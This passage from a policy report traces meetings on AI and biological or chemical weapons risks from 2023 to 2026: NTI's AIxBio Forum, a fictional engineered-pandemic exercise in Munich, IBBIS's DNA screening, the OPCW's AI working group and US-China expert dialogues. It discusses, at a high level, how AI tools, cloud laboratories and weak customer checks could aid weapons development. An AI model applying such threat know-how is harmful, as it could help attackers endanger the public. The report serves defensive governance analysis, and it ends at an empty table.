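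NTI leaned towards making the Forum independent, mainly because it had doubts about a new UN body. An independent Forum could work with a "coalition of the willing", a group of supportive states that might grow over time. Such a group can move quickly because it doesn't need the consent of reluctant governments, but those governments are not obliged to follow its recommendations. The BWC decides by consensus, so its decisions have every member's agreement but are slow to reach.

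### Hazardous and proprietary information

The people Carter and colleagues interviewed in 2023 disagreed about how to handle information hazards. A few thought the most sensitive work belonged inside intelligence or security agencies. Others preferred cooperation between government and a restricted set of trusted companies and individuals, and one wanted a formal mechanism independent of governments. Some interviewees also complained that specialists were so reluctant to describe the dangers in detail that developers could not design safeguards against them.

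In the white paper, NTI identified the subjects most likely to cause problems: particular biological hazards, worrying outputs from AI models, and the details of how safeguards work, which could also be proprietary. NTI did not choose among the interviewees' proposals. It left the Forum to reach a shared understanding of information hazards at its early meetings, and said the Forum would need to establish practices for sharing information.

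Two years later NTI adopted strict rules for a new group that compares methods of testing AI models for biological capabilities. Under NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), participants may discuss only information already lawfully public, and only at a high level. They may not share proprietary data, exact prompts or ways around a model's safeguards. The Chatham House Rule applies. Members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, but NTI does not publish the list. Export controls may be one reason for this caution, because the 2023 interviewees warned that these laws could restrict what people share with developers and testers.

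The rules make it easier for competitors from different countries to meet. They also prevent one developer from telling another about an unpublished safety failure, which is among the most useful things it could report. Participants can speak candidly about the weaknesses of published tests, but they need another channel for anything confidential.

### Who has paid for the Forum

NTI wrote in the white paper that philanthropies or governments could fund the Forum, and that whoever led it should protect it from undue influence by any single organisation or government. NTI also wanted the Forum to be open about its finances, but did not give a budget or limit the share that one donor could provide. NTI put the paper forward in June 2024, so it aimed to make the Forum independent between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

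NTI has convened the Forum since the beginning but does not name its funders on the project's web page. The known grants are for related work. Carter and her colleagues thanked Fidelity Charitable for supporting the 2023 report that proposed the Forum. Fidelity Charitable is an American charity that distributes money on the advice of its account holders, so its name does not reveal whose money it was. The November 2024 report on biological AI models acknowledges support from both Fidelity Charitable and Sentinel Bio. Sentinel Bio, a new philanthropic fund, had joined NTI and CEPI earlier that year as a founding signatory of NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, an agreement to build biosecurity into research funding. Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio is also a listed member of the Forum.

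Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended a larger grant of $7,831,500 over three years for NTI's biological programme as a whole, including work to safeguard gene synthesis and strengthen the international regime against biological weapons. Its description of the grant does not mention AI or the Forum. Jaime Yassif, who oversees NTI's biological work, previously led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, where she recommended and managed about $40 million in grants.

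OpenAI has also funded an NTI project on how developers and biosecurity experts can share information about AI risks across borders. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reported that NTI was one of 14 organisations sharing $1 million, and that its portion was unclear. An equal split would give each about $71,000. The project addresses the problem the white paper left unsolved, but the article does not connect the grant to the Forum.

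On this evidence, philanthropic grants to NTI probably paid for most of the Forum's early work, although no public document ties a particular grant to it. None of these grants came from a government. The overlap between funders, organisers and members does not show that donors influenced the Forum's conclusions, but without donors' names and the amounts they gave, outsiders cannot check whether the Forum has avoided the dependence on a single donor that NTI warned against.

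## Meetings around the Munich Security Conference and the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

While NTI was setting up the AIxBio Global Forum, it raised the subject at conferences that senior officials already attended. One was the Munich Security Conference, where heads of government, ministers, military officers and security experts meet each February. From November 2023, governments held a series of AI summits, and biosecurity organisations arranged their own meetings around some of them.

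### The Munich exercises

NTI has used the Munich conference mainly for tabletop exercises. It writes a crisis scenario and reveals it in stages, called moves. After each move, a small group of senior people discusses what has gone wrong and what governments and industry could do about it. NTI later publishes a report.

NTI's series of exercises began in 2019. NTI intended the 2020 exercise to highlight the biological risks of fast-moving technology and to examine ways of deterring states and other sophisticated actors from developing weapons. It gathered 19 current and former leaders and experts in March 2021, and the same number met online in February 2022 for the fourth exercise by NTI's count (NTI 2022). NTI's *Report Launch* describes the February 2025 exercise as the fifth, so evidently none took place in 2023 or 2024.

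In 2024 NTI held a roundtable on AI and the life sciences instead. NTI (2024) announced speakers including Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security policy, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. In 2026 NTI's biological roundtable was on the BWC. According to NTI (2026), participants discussed proposals for AI-assisted verification and wanted the treaty to involve private industry more. NTI mentions no exercise that year, although Table.Media's *Between deterrence and civil protection* (2026) reports that people at the conference examined scenarios with chemical, biological and radiological risks.

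The 2025 exercise was therefore NTI's only one in Munich between 2024 and 2026. AI was its subject, but no frontier developer took part.

### A pandemic in three moves

NTI's Ernest Moniz and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger co-chaired the exercise on 13 February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) names the 14 other participants. They included Diggans and his chief executive at Twist, the head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, former American officials and the chair of CEPI, the foundation that finances vaccine research. Two came from Chinese institutions: Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The participant closest to the AI industry worked for the consultancy Accenture.

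The first move is set on 15 July 2026. Doctors in several cities of a fictional country, Ankovia, report an unusual virus related to one that commonly gives children mild respiratory illness. It has caused 54,712 cases and 821 deaths in 13 countries, and scientists find signs of genetic engineering. The players discussed how someone might have used biodesign tools to make the virus, and why there were so few safeguards to prevent it.

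By the second move, four weeks later, there are 363,333 cases and the World Health Organization (WHO) has declared a pandemic emergency. Investigators trace the virus to KILL-9, an apocalyptic group whose members include trained virologists. The group posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy synthetic DNA and equipment, and used three kinds of biodesign tool. AI is also speeding up work on a vaccine.

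The third move jumps to August 2027. There have been about 857 million cases and 60 million deaths, and a vaccine is only now reaching the public. The players become members of an international commission of inquiry and have to recommend ways to prevent another such attack.

Staff at Deloitte built the mathematical model behind these numbers. At first each infected person passes the virus to 2.4 others over ten days. From day 30, masks and social distancing cut this by 40 per cent, to 1.44, which slows the epidemic but does not end it, because each person still infects more than one other. One infected person in ten becomes paralysed and needs a ventilator for 28 days. With 857 million cases, about 86 million people would need one, but the model assumes about 658,000 ventilators worldwide, enough for fewer than nine million patients a year. This shortage causes nearly all the deaths in the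 model.

The figures on transmission come from outbreaks of the natural virus, and those on masks and distancing come from Covid-19. But NTI's team invented the one-in-ten rate of paralysis and assumed that nobody had any immunity. The death toll therefore illustrates how much harm such a virus could do, but does not measure how likely anyone is to succeed in making one, with or without AI.

The players judged the scenario plausible and agreed that governments should not wait to act. They also thought that, for now, only technically sophisticated people could make such a virus with biodesign tools. Some pointed to obstacles that AI does little to remove, such as access to materials and practical skills learned only in a laboratory. KILL-9 had both, so the exercise examined how AI might help experts and did not address how it might help novices.

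This choice of attacker partly answers a criticism made in TIME that work on AI and weapons concentrates too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups. NTI's attackers were an organised group, though their weapon was still a pandemic virus. In the discussion, one participant argued that states already have the expertise to make biological weapons and so have less need of AI. Another suggested that AI might help non-state groups mainly with attack and states mainly with defence, for example through faster vaccine development and better detection of outbreaks.

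### The players' verdict on six measures

As members of the commission, the players considered six ways to prevent the misuse of biodesign tools. They assessed how effective and feasible each would be and how much it would hold back useful science. Then they said whether to adopt, reject or further explore each one.

| Measure | What it would involve | The players' view |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users prove that they have a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks for more dangerous tools | The most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science |
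| Incentives | Grants, tax relief or faster approval for those who adopt safeguards | Supported, especially at national level, where governments control research funds |
| Built-in screening | The tool checks its own designs and refuses or flags dangerous ones | Medium to high effectiveness, but the technology is immature; one player said current tools "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Developers agree on voluntary standards | Easy to introduce, but several players doubted that they would stop a determined attacker |
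| Punishment | Prosecution, sanctions or export controls | Sharply divided, with doubts that countries could agree on enforcement |
| Controls on training data | Restrictions on who can use data about dangerous pathogens | The least support: most players would reject them or explore them only in limited contexts |

Players objected to data controls on the grounds that the data were already available in countless public databases. But Severance and colleagues define the measure as covering only data that are not yet public or that scientists produce in future, and they acknowledge that the players said little about either. The poor rating is therefore good evidence that nobody expects to withdraw published data, but weaker evidence against keeping new data on, say, what makes a virus more transmissible away from most users.

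Managed access did well partly because players thought it could preserve what academics value about open publication. A shared platform can still be easy to use, and other scientists can still check and maintain its tools. Several players warned that the checks must not shut out researchers from particular regions or backgrounds, and that scientists would trust the system only if they helped design it.

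The players also wanted the developers of biological AI models to lead in setting standards. They cited the example of companies that sell synthetic DNA, which had agreed among themselves to screen orders and customers, partly to reduce their legal risk and influence future regulation. Twist, one of those companies, had two people there, so the players heard about the industry's record from an interested party. None of the 14 represented a company or laboratory known mainly for building biological AI models, so nobody could say on the developers' behalf whether they would accept the task.

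NTI published the report in December 2025, ten months after the exercise, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Its four recommendations are the work of Severance and her co-authors, who state that the players do not necessarily share them:

- governments, companies and philanthropists should fund research on safeguards;
- governments should set up institutes for AI safety and security with biology as part of their mission;
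- countries should develop good practice together through a global platform;
- scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks, speed up vaccine development and find weapons programmes.

The players had rated managed access as feasible, but the report recommends only more research on it. It names NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum as an example of a global platform and calls for more international support for the Forum. According to the report, the players saw a need for an official international forum because they thought the BWC and WHO lacked the expertise and speed to deal with AI, but they were wary of creating new formal regimes. NTI's Forum would not require a new regime, but it is unofficial, so it only partly matches what the players wanted. Recommending it also served the interests of NTI, which wrote the scenario, ran the discussion and drew the conclusions.

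### Other events in Munich

Several other organisations raised biosecurity at the 2025 conference. In *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*, Andrew Hebbeler, CEPI's director of biosecurity, describes a separate simulation that CEPI ran with the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The 100 Days Mission aims to have vaccines ready within about three months of identifying a new pandemic threat.

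On 15 February, young biosecurity specialists from the Global South signed a declaration at an event that CEPI, NTI and Brown University's Pandemic Center convened. One of the event's aims, according to NTI (2025), was to develop recommendations for protecting AI and other new technology against misuse. In the declaration, as NTI summarises it, the signatories ask international partners to make biosafety and biosecurity part of the 100 Days Mission and of biological research generally. The three organisers endorsed the declaration.

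### The launch of IBBIS

NTI launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) at the Munich conference on 15 February 2024. IBBIS is the clearest example of a new institution connected with these meetings. The speakers announced for the launch included Jeremy Farrar, then WHO's chief scientist, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, where the Tianjin Guidelines originated.

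The proposal for IBBIS came from NTI rather than the conference, and NTI had already formed an international steering group to guide its development. By late 2023 IBBIS had an executive director, Piers Millett. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international cooperation, had also by then chosen it as one of ten projects, from about 70, to receive training and mentoring, according to NTI. Munich gave IBBIS publicity and an audience of officials who might support it. Devex, a news service on international development, covered the launch but attributed to IBBIS the claim that it was the first international organisation of its kind.

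IBBIS is based in Geneva, where the BWC delegations meet. At the launch, NTI named an advisory group of 13 people. Four were from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and the others came from China, Georgia, India, Indonesia, Jamaica, Jordan, Pakistan, the Philippines and Zambia. They came from a much wider range of countries than the people NTI interviewed for its 2023 report on AI, although an advisory group may not have much control over an organisation. NTI found philanthropic donors who paid the initial operating costs.

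The first product, the Common Mechanism, was ready on the day of the launch. Companies can use this software to check orders for synthetic DNA, and the customers who place them, before making the DNA. NTI wanted it to be affordable for every DNA company in the world. The players in the 2025 exercise later said that many legitimate companies in the supply chain cannot afford to look for attempts at misuse. They also feared that attackers would use AI to get orders past the screening, which a low price would not prevent.

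IBBIS has since worked on ISO 20688-2, an international standard for making DNA. Companies that sell double-stranded DNA can use its section on biosafety and biosecurity as a guide to screening orders and customers, but the section gives few details of how to do so, according to *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a set of slides about IBBIS's work (Peresson, 2025). IBBIS was assessing the standard's biosecurity provisions, writing supplementary guidance for DNA producers and holding international workshops to build agreement on it. It was also surveying suppliers' practices and encouraging more suppliers to use screening tools. Peresson noted that use of the existing tools varied.

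NTI had planned a broader role for IBBIS: helping research funders set biosecurity standards, advising universities and companies on oversight, working with journals on publishing sensitive findings, and proposing incentives or rules to governments. In 2024 NTI expected it to move beyond DNA screening within three years. The 2025 slides are almost entirely about DNA, but their audience came from that industry, so they may not show everything IBBIS was doing.

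IBBIS's focus on DNA is useful for addressing AI risks because anyone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to turn the design into physical material. A DNA company can check the order whichever AI model the customer used, and without the model developer's cooperation. IBBIS could therefore start work before anyone had settled how to regulate AI models.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The unofficial work on biology took place alongside the main programme. At AI Fringe, NTI launched its proposal for a forum. The governments at the summit named biotechnology as one of the areas where AI especially concerned them.

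At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union made commitments on creating AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models. Frontier developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and TIME writes that they have publicly committed to reducing risks across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. As a result, organisers of later unofficial meetings had specialists in government to invite and could question the companies about their promises.

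Governments were also starting to hold their own meetings on the subject. In October 2024 the Biden administration hosted an international summit on AI in the life sciences, which Axios' *Global summit blends AI and biotech* (2024) called the first of its kind. Much of the interest was in benefits, such as new cures and hardier crops, and in the shortage of good scientific data for training models. A government could bring other governments together more easily than NTI could, but its agenda also had to serve its own national interest in biotechnology.

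### Two meetings in Paris

The Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 came just before that year's Munich conference. NTI and the research organisation RAND held an official side event in Paris for staff of AI safety institutes, AI developers, policymakers and biosecurity specialists. According to NTI, the meeting aimed to find a shared way of deciding when an AI model's biological capabilities pose an unacceptable risk, to plan research on technical safeguards, and to help the safety institutes work together.

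The participants thought technical experts should first agree on such "red lines" and then win political support for them. Experts from the safety institutes said a common research agenda would be useful and that they would welcome help from outside government. The participants also discussed enlarging the institutes' international network and involving the institutes in the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's account mentions no agreed threshold or joint text. It also does not name the developers, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies with the most capable models were there.

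Developers attended NTI's meeting in Paris but not its exercise in Munich two or three days later, because the two meetings needed different people. Participants in Paris discussed tests and thresholds, which developers know more about than anyone else. For Munich, NTI wanted senior figures who could bring the issue to security officials' attention. As a result, the Munich players recommended duties for developers without hearing from any of the largest ones.

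The second Paris meeting was a two-hour session on 11 February at the École normale supérieure, a French university. ENS-PSL's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists its speakers:

- Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security;
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded;
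- Friederike Grosse-Holz of the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law;
- Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament;
- Catherine Régis of Canada's AI safety institute;
- Sophie Peresson, who wrote the slides on IBBIS;
- Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

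This session brought together a representative of the largest developers and people who write and apply European law. It was therefore a more direct route to regulation than the Munich exercise, where the German microbiologist was the only participant listed under a government body. But the developers' representative came from the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for its member companies collectively, not for any one of them.

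After Paris, NTI said it would press for attention to biosecurity and to the risks that AI poses to nuclear security at later AI summits. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Chemical weapons received less attention in this work. The companies' public commitments covered them, but the Munich exercise and both Paris meetings were about biology.

### When a developer is the host

AI companies can also convene such meetings. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it would hold a biodefence summit in July for selected government researchers and non-governmental organisations. The planned topics were the risks of misuse and how OpenAI's models could speed up research.

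A company that hosts such a meeting can show its guests unpublished test results, which NTI cannot do, but it also chooses the guests and the results they see. If the meeting covers both the dangers of the company's models and their usefulness to government laboratories, the company is discussing a safety problem with possible customers. The guests may still ask hard questions, but they depend on the host for the evidence and probably for their next invitation.

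Sponsoring a meeting gives a company less control than hosting it. In 2025, *Foreign Policy* magazine hosted the Emerging Threats Forum, a side event in Munich, with seven partners, including Microsoft, NTI, CEPI and the Gates Foundation. No single partner was responsible for the whole event.

Non-profit hosts have interests too. NTI, for example, recommended its own Forum. But it named the players in its exercise, described their disagreements and separated its recommendations from their views, so readers can see where the two differ. A developer could publish the same information about its meetings without revealing anything confidential about its models. It could also let an outside organisation choose some of the guests and write the report.

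## AI meetings at the chemical weapons organisation, 2024 to 2026

The OPCW itself convened many of the meetings on AI and chemical weapons, starting with a meeting of experts in April 2024. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, and its Scientific Advisory Board can turn experts' advice into an official document for all 193 member states, whereas an organiser such as NTI can only publish a report that governments may not read. The OPCW's meetings led to a 120-page report on AI in March 2026. Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer known to have helped write it.

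### From The Hague to Rabat

Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, invited ten outside experts to The Hague on 22 and 23 April 2024 to explain what AI could do in chemistry and what was likely to come next. In June he spoke in Berlin at a German foreign ministry conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction. In July he told the Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees the OPCW's work, that he would set up a temporary working group on AI.

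The largest meeting came after that decision, when the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024 on what AI means for the CWC. The OPCW counted 190 participants from 46 States Parties, a little under a quarter of the membership, while Barlaman Today's *Morocco Hosts Successfully First AI Conference on Chemical Weapons Treaty* (2024) put the number of participants at over 200. The conference page advertised fifty expert speakers. The OPCW said participants came from governments, international and non-governmental organisations, universities and the chemical industry. It did not list AI companies, and it is unclear whether any frontier developer spoke.

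The OPCW Secretariat's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes the working group as building on the momentum of Rabat and the earlier events. However, Arias had announced the group three months before Rabat, so the conference may have influenced its agenda but not the decision to create it.

Morocco provided the venue, and its foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, chaired the opening with Arias. According to MAP, the state news agency, Bourita wanted the conference to deepen talks on new dimensions of disarmament, improve shared understanding of the challenges from AI, and find ways to strengthen the treaty's key provisions. Participants discussed verification, chemical safety, and misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups. In a joint press release at the close, the OPCW (2024) and Morocco's National Authority, the office that carries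 out the treaty there, thanked everyone for the discussions. The press release did not commit any other government to action.

MAP, the host country's own news agency, later reported that OPCW officials and member states had "highly commended" Morocco's work. A Moroccan expert, Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University, went on to become vice-chair of the working group, and she ran its last full meeting when the chair could not attend, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

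### The AI Research Challenge

In July 2024 the Secretariat also invited research teams to propose ways AI could help the OPCW do its job. The European Union and the United Kingdom paid for this AI Research Challenge, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*. The Secretariat's evaluators chose four projects, all intended to help identify chemicals or improve forensic work on them. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for example, set out to develop software to help investigators compare samples of chemical warfare agents. The Korea Military Academy worked on a large dataset on the properties of organophosphorus compounds, the chemical family that includes nerve agents.

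The Challenge therefore covered the benefits of AI and left misuse to the working group. The teams had until the end of 2025 to finish. In March 2026 the working group wrote only that the outcomes "may provide useful inputs", so it is too early to say whether inspectors could rely on any of the four tools.

### Fifteen experts and a one-year mandate

Arias asked the working group to identify how AI could support or undermine the CWC in six technical areas, from planning chemical reactions to training inspectors. He also asked which signs might reveal misuse and which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to adopt. The group began work on 1 January 2025 and had one year.

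Three of the working group's 15 members sat on the Advisory Board. The members' employers were in 12 countries, including China, Mexico, Morocco, the Philippines and South Africa. The OPCW counts 14 States Parties, probably because it goes by members' nationality. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) lists Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind in the UK as an Australian, for example. Kuiper appears to have led one of the group's four subgroups. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, worked for the consultancy Accenture. The European Union and the United States funded the work, and China hosted one of the three full meetings.

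Members gave ten of the 26 presentations that the group heard, and Secretariat staff gave three. The others came from invited speakers.

| Meeting | Speakers from companies | Other invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, IBM, molecule.one | None |
| Shanghai, June 2025 | NVIDIA, Chemical.AI | Academics working in China, Morocco, Poland and South Korea |
| The Hague, September 2025 | On Demand Pharmaceuticals | Academics working in Austria, Brazil and the Netherlands; the International Atomic Energy Agency; an Italian foundation |

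OpenAI and Anthropic had no members in the group, and neither was invited to present what it knew about the risks of AI in chemistry. The group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions on those risks into draft text, which the members then reviewed.

Specialist software companies were better represented. Chemical.AI and molecule.one both make tools for planning chemical syntheses, and Chemical.AI supplied a member as well as a speaker. Their representatives know what their products can do, but the group was also deciding how closely the OPCW should watch companies like theirs.

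### How AI could help inspectors

The most developed proposal concerns the declarations that states submit about their chemical sites and activities. Software would convert old and new declarations into searchable text, translate them and extract the relevant data. A specialist would check and approve each record, and the system would log every change. The Secretariat could then use AI to look for inconsistencies, such as a shipment that one country reports exporting but no other country reports receiving.

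AI could also help inspectors identify chemicals. Laboratory instruments record how a substance interacts with light or how its molecules break apart, which produces a characteristic pattern. A model trained on many such patterns might recognise a substance faster than an analyst, or combine weak signals from several sensors. The group wanted independent checks of how well these models perform, and suggested workshops with the OPCW's Designated Laboratories, which analyse samples for it. This caution is sensible because a wrong identification of a battlefield sample could support a false accusation or clear a guilty government, whereas if software misreads a declaration, a specialist can compare the result with the original.

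Other suggestions would change less. Inspectors could study satellite images with AI before a visit, train in simulated chemical plants, and consult a chatbot on a system cut off from outside networks. Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that people must stay in control of all these uses.

The group also advised the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers, which would compete for funding with the OPCW's existing work. In its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK government was still calling for the OPCW to restore its 241 industry inspections and for more regular funding for the OPCW's missions in Syria.

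### How AI could help someone break the treaty

Making a highly toxic chemical has traditionally required practical experience and hard-to-get ingredients and equipment. The group found that synthesis-planning software can now supply some of the missing knowledge. It cited the toxic-molecule experiment that began with the Spiez conference as an example of how easily someone could redirect a drug-discovery tool. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are, and anyone can install certain open-source tools on their own computer.

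The group paid particular attention to the use of such software with cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry out the work. Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. Customers need not buy chemicals or touch equipment, so authorities looking for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity, but the provider would see the order. Cloud laboratories could therefore become a point of control, much as DNA companies are for biology, if they check their customers and keep records.

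In "self-driving" laboratories, the software also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. The group cited a review by Alexander Tobias and Adam Wahab, who thought the security problems were manageable if humans remained accountable and cybersecurity was strong.

For companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, the group considered three safeguards that experts had proposed for biology:

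- check a user's identity and purpose before giving access to advanced functions;
- block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals;
- test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

These measures resemble the managed access and built-in screening that the Munich players discussed, and they have the same weakness with downloaded tools. The OPCW cannot require them either. The group acknowledged that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI and suggested that it contribute to certification standards instead.

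The group also wanted the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual queries on a synthesis platform or work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. It proposed workshops with experts from States Parties to work on the list. The warning signs will be difficult to use in practice, because chemists developing painkillers or pesticides may have good reasons to ask about toxic compounds, and the platform's operator usually holds the record of their queries. An authority would need the operator's cooperation and some way to tell legitimate queries from criminal ones.

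Under one recommendation, the Secretariat would explore using AI to map chemicals related to known warfare agents and to find threats that the treaty's schedules miss. Inspectors would be better prepared, but the map would be dangerous if it leaked.

The group's approach had two limits. It based its findings on presentations and published research, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements of how much AI helps an attacker. Its six areas also focused mainly on laboratory work. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, a statement to the OPCW's annual conference, Ghionis (2025) pointed out that people also use AI for communication, transport, planning and logistics. An attacker needs all of these, and a general-purpose chatbot can help with them. The group recognised that people could misuse large language models, but its recommendation on contacting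 vendors concerns chemistry software, and none of its 16 recommendations specifically mentions frontier developers.

### Training for developing countries

The OPCW's first training programme on AI took place in Shanghai from 17 to 20 June 2025, the week before the working group met there. China organised it with the Secretariat. The 39 participants, from 28 States Parties, heard from 12 experts and visited a chemical industry park and a university. In a session on the benefits of such software for research, one presenter demonstrated an online tool that works out how to make known and unknown compounds, the kind of software that the working group was worried about.

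The programme used Chinese rules and practices as its main examples of AI governance. Participants raised data privacy, malfunctioning AI and the widening technology gap between countries, and called for better access to AI. The Secretariat concluded that the workshop had enabled participants, particularly those from developing economies, to take a fuller part in policy discussions, but it gave no evidence of what they did afterwards.

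The OPCW planned to repeat the workshop every year, add an AI module to its existing courses and find activities suited to African members. It was also examining whether AI could help it review draft national laws implementing the treaty. The working group later recommended a "twinning" scheme, in which countries with advanced AI would train and advise countries where it is less developed. The Secretariat ended its account of the workshop by inviting contributions from member states, which suggests that at least some of these plans lacked secure funding.

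### How advice reaches the member states

The OPCW has a fixed procedure for expert advice. According to Hotchkiss and Clapham, the Director-General writes a temporary group's terms of reference in consultation with its chair. The group reports to the Advisory Board, the Board advises the Director-General, and the Director-General replies in writing to the member states. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) is one such reply, addressed by Director-General Arias to the Executive Council. Delegations can raise the matter at the Council, whose July 2025 agenda had separate items for the Advisory Board and for emerging technologies.

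Member states therefore receive the advice whether or not they asked for it, but they do not have to act on it. Delegates in Geneva had no comparable procedure because they were still negotiating the proposal for a scientific advisory mechanism under the BWC.

The recommendation to keep monitoring AI shows how the procedure works over several years. In 2018 the Advisory Board advised the OPCW to continue assessing AI and related fields, and the Board held a two-day workshop in June 2022 to carry this out. In its 2023 report to the Review Conference, which examines how the treaty is working, the Board recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI in chemistry and consider both the opportunities and the risks. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), Arias called the spread of AI particularly striking. He then convened the April 2024 meeting and created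 the working group. In March 2026 the group made 16 recommendations, the first of which was that the OPCW continue to monitor AI.

The procedure kept AI under discussion for eight years and turned general advice into meetings, a budget and a detailed report. It also led again to a recommendation to keep monitoring the subject. Some newer proposals are more practical, such as a list of software vendors for the Secretariat to contact and partnerships between AI developers, chemists and arms control experts. The Secretariat can start on these largely by itself, but bigger changes to verification need the agreement of governments.

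In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias told delegations on 10 March that the report was already on the organisation's website but still needed formal adoption by the Advisory Board and then his endorsement. The next day the OPCW announced a "landmark report", according to CBW Events' catalogue *OPCW institutional documents*. The Board's next session was due from 5 to 8 May, and Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland took over from Arias in July. It remains unconfirmed whether the Board adopted the report or whether either Director-General endorsed it.

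### The annual conferences

All States Parties meet in The Hague each November at the Conference of the States Parties. Organisations hold side events there, which produce no official document unless a delegation takes up what it heard. It is unclear which side events from 2024 to 2026 dealt with AI, or whether a frontier AI developer spoke at any of them.

Statements by non-governmental organisations are easier to trace. In November 2024 Roul and Kiyaei (2024) called on the OPCW to take proactive measures against threats from AI, and mentioned the conferences in Berlin and Rabat. A year later the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group concerned with AI and existential risks, opened its statement with almost the same paragraph and then listed what had happened since. These organisations can raise a concern with every delegation, but nobody has to reply to them, whereas the Director-General has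 to reply to the Advisory Board.

At the 2025 conference the Republic of Korea (2025) welcomed the working group's work and said it looked forward to the findings. By October 2026 Britain had told the Executive Council that states should update verification in light of new technology, including through the Review Conference in 2028, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

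The 2026 conference, the first under Dallafior, opened on 23 November. Britain again raised AI, and the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* described it as useful for verification but also able to change the threat. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that delegates were due to consider changes to the OPCW's programme and budget for 2027. That budget may matter more in the short term than any wording on AI for the working group's proposals on staff, software and training, though it is unclear whether the changes included money for them.

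## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese, American and other experts, 2024 to 2026

China and the United States both supported the OPCW's working group on AI, but its subject was chemistry. Experts from the two countries discussed biological weapons and the risks of AI in general mostly in unofficial dialogues. Official talks were rare. The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026.

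### From autonomous weapons to biology

INHR, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva with an American parent body, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a "trilateral" dialogue between the United States, China and an international group. According to INHR, the members include retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and people from the private sector. They come from the United States, China, Russia, India, Korea, Britain, Ireland, France, Switzerland, Poland, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. They mainly discuss the safety of military AI.

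In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), two American participants described how such talks work. The place, month and planned new theme match INHR's account, and one of the two, retired general Jack Shanahan, is a fellow at CNAS, though the article does not name the organisers. The talks began to cover AI in about 2018. By 2020 the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalled that the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions in writing.

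The Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, according to the other American, a former senior official. The Americans responded with hypothetical crises. In one, a fault in a weapon's algorithm causes it to shoot down another country's aircraft, killing the pilot. Nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how it had tested the system. The participants therefore turned to testing, and in December 2024 they completed a set of 22 practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises. One is for governments to consider standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI.

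In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, the United States and online. Its members took part as individuals. The former official hoped the group would eventually produce standards on chemical and biological weapons, as the dialogue was doing for military testing. During 2025 the group met other specialists at the AI for Good Summit and a BWC meeting, both in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, paid for the wider dialogue.

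### The 20 recommendations of December 2025

The group's work led to 20 recommendations to governments. They cover both general-purpose and biological AI models, but only where misuse could have a global impact. This narrow scope probably made agreement easier, because a pandemic would threaten every participant's country.

| Group | Numbers | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
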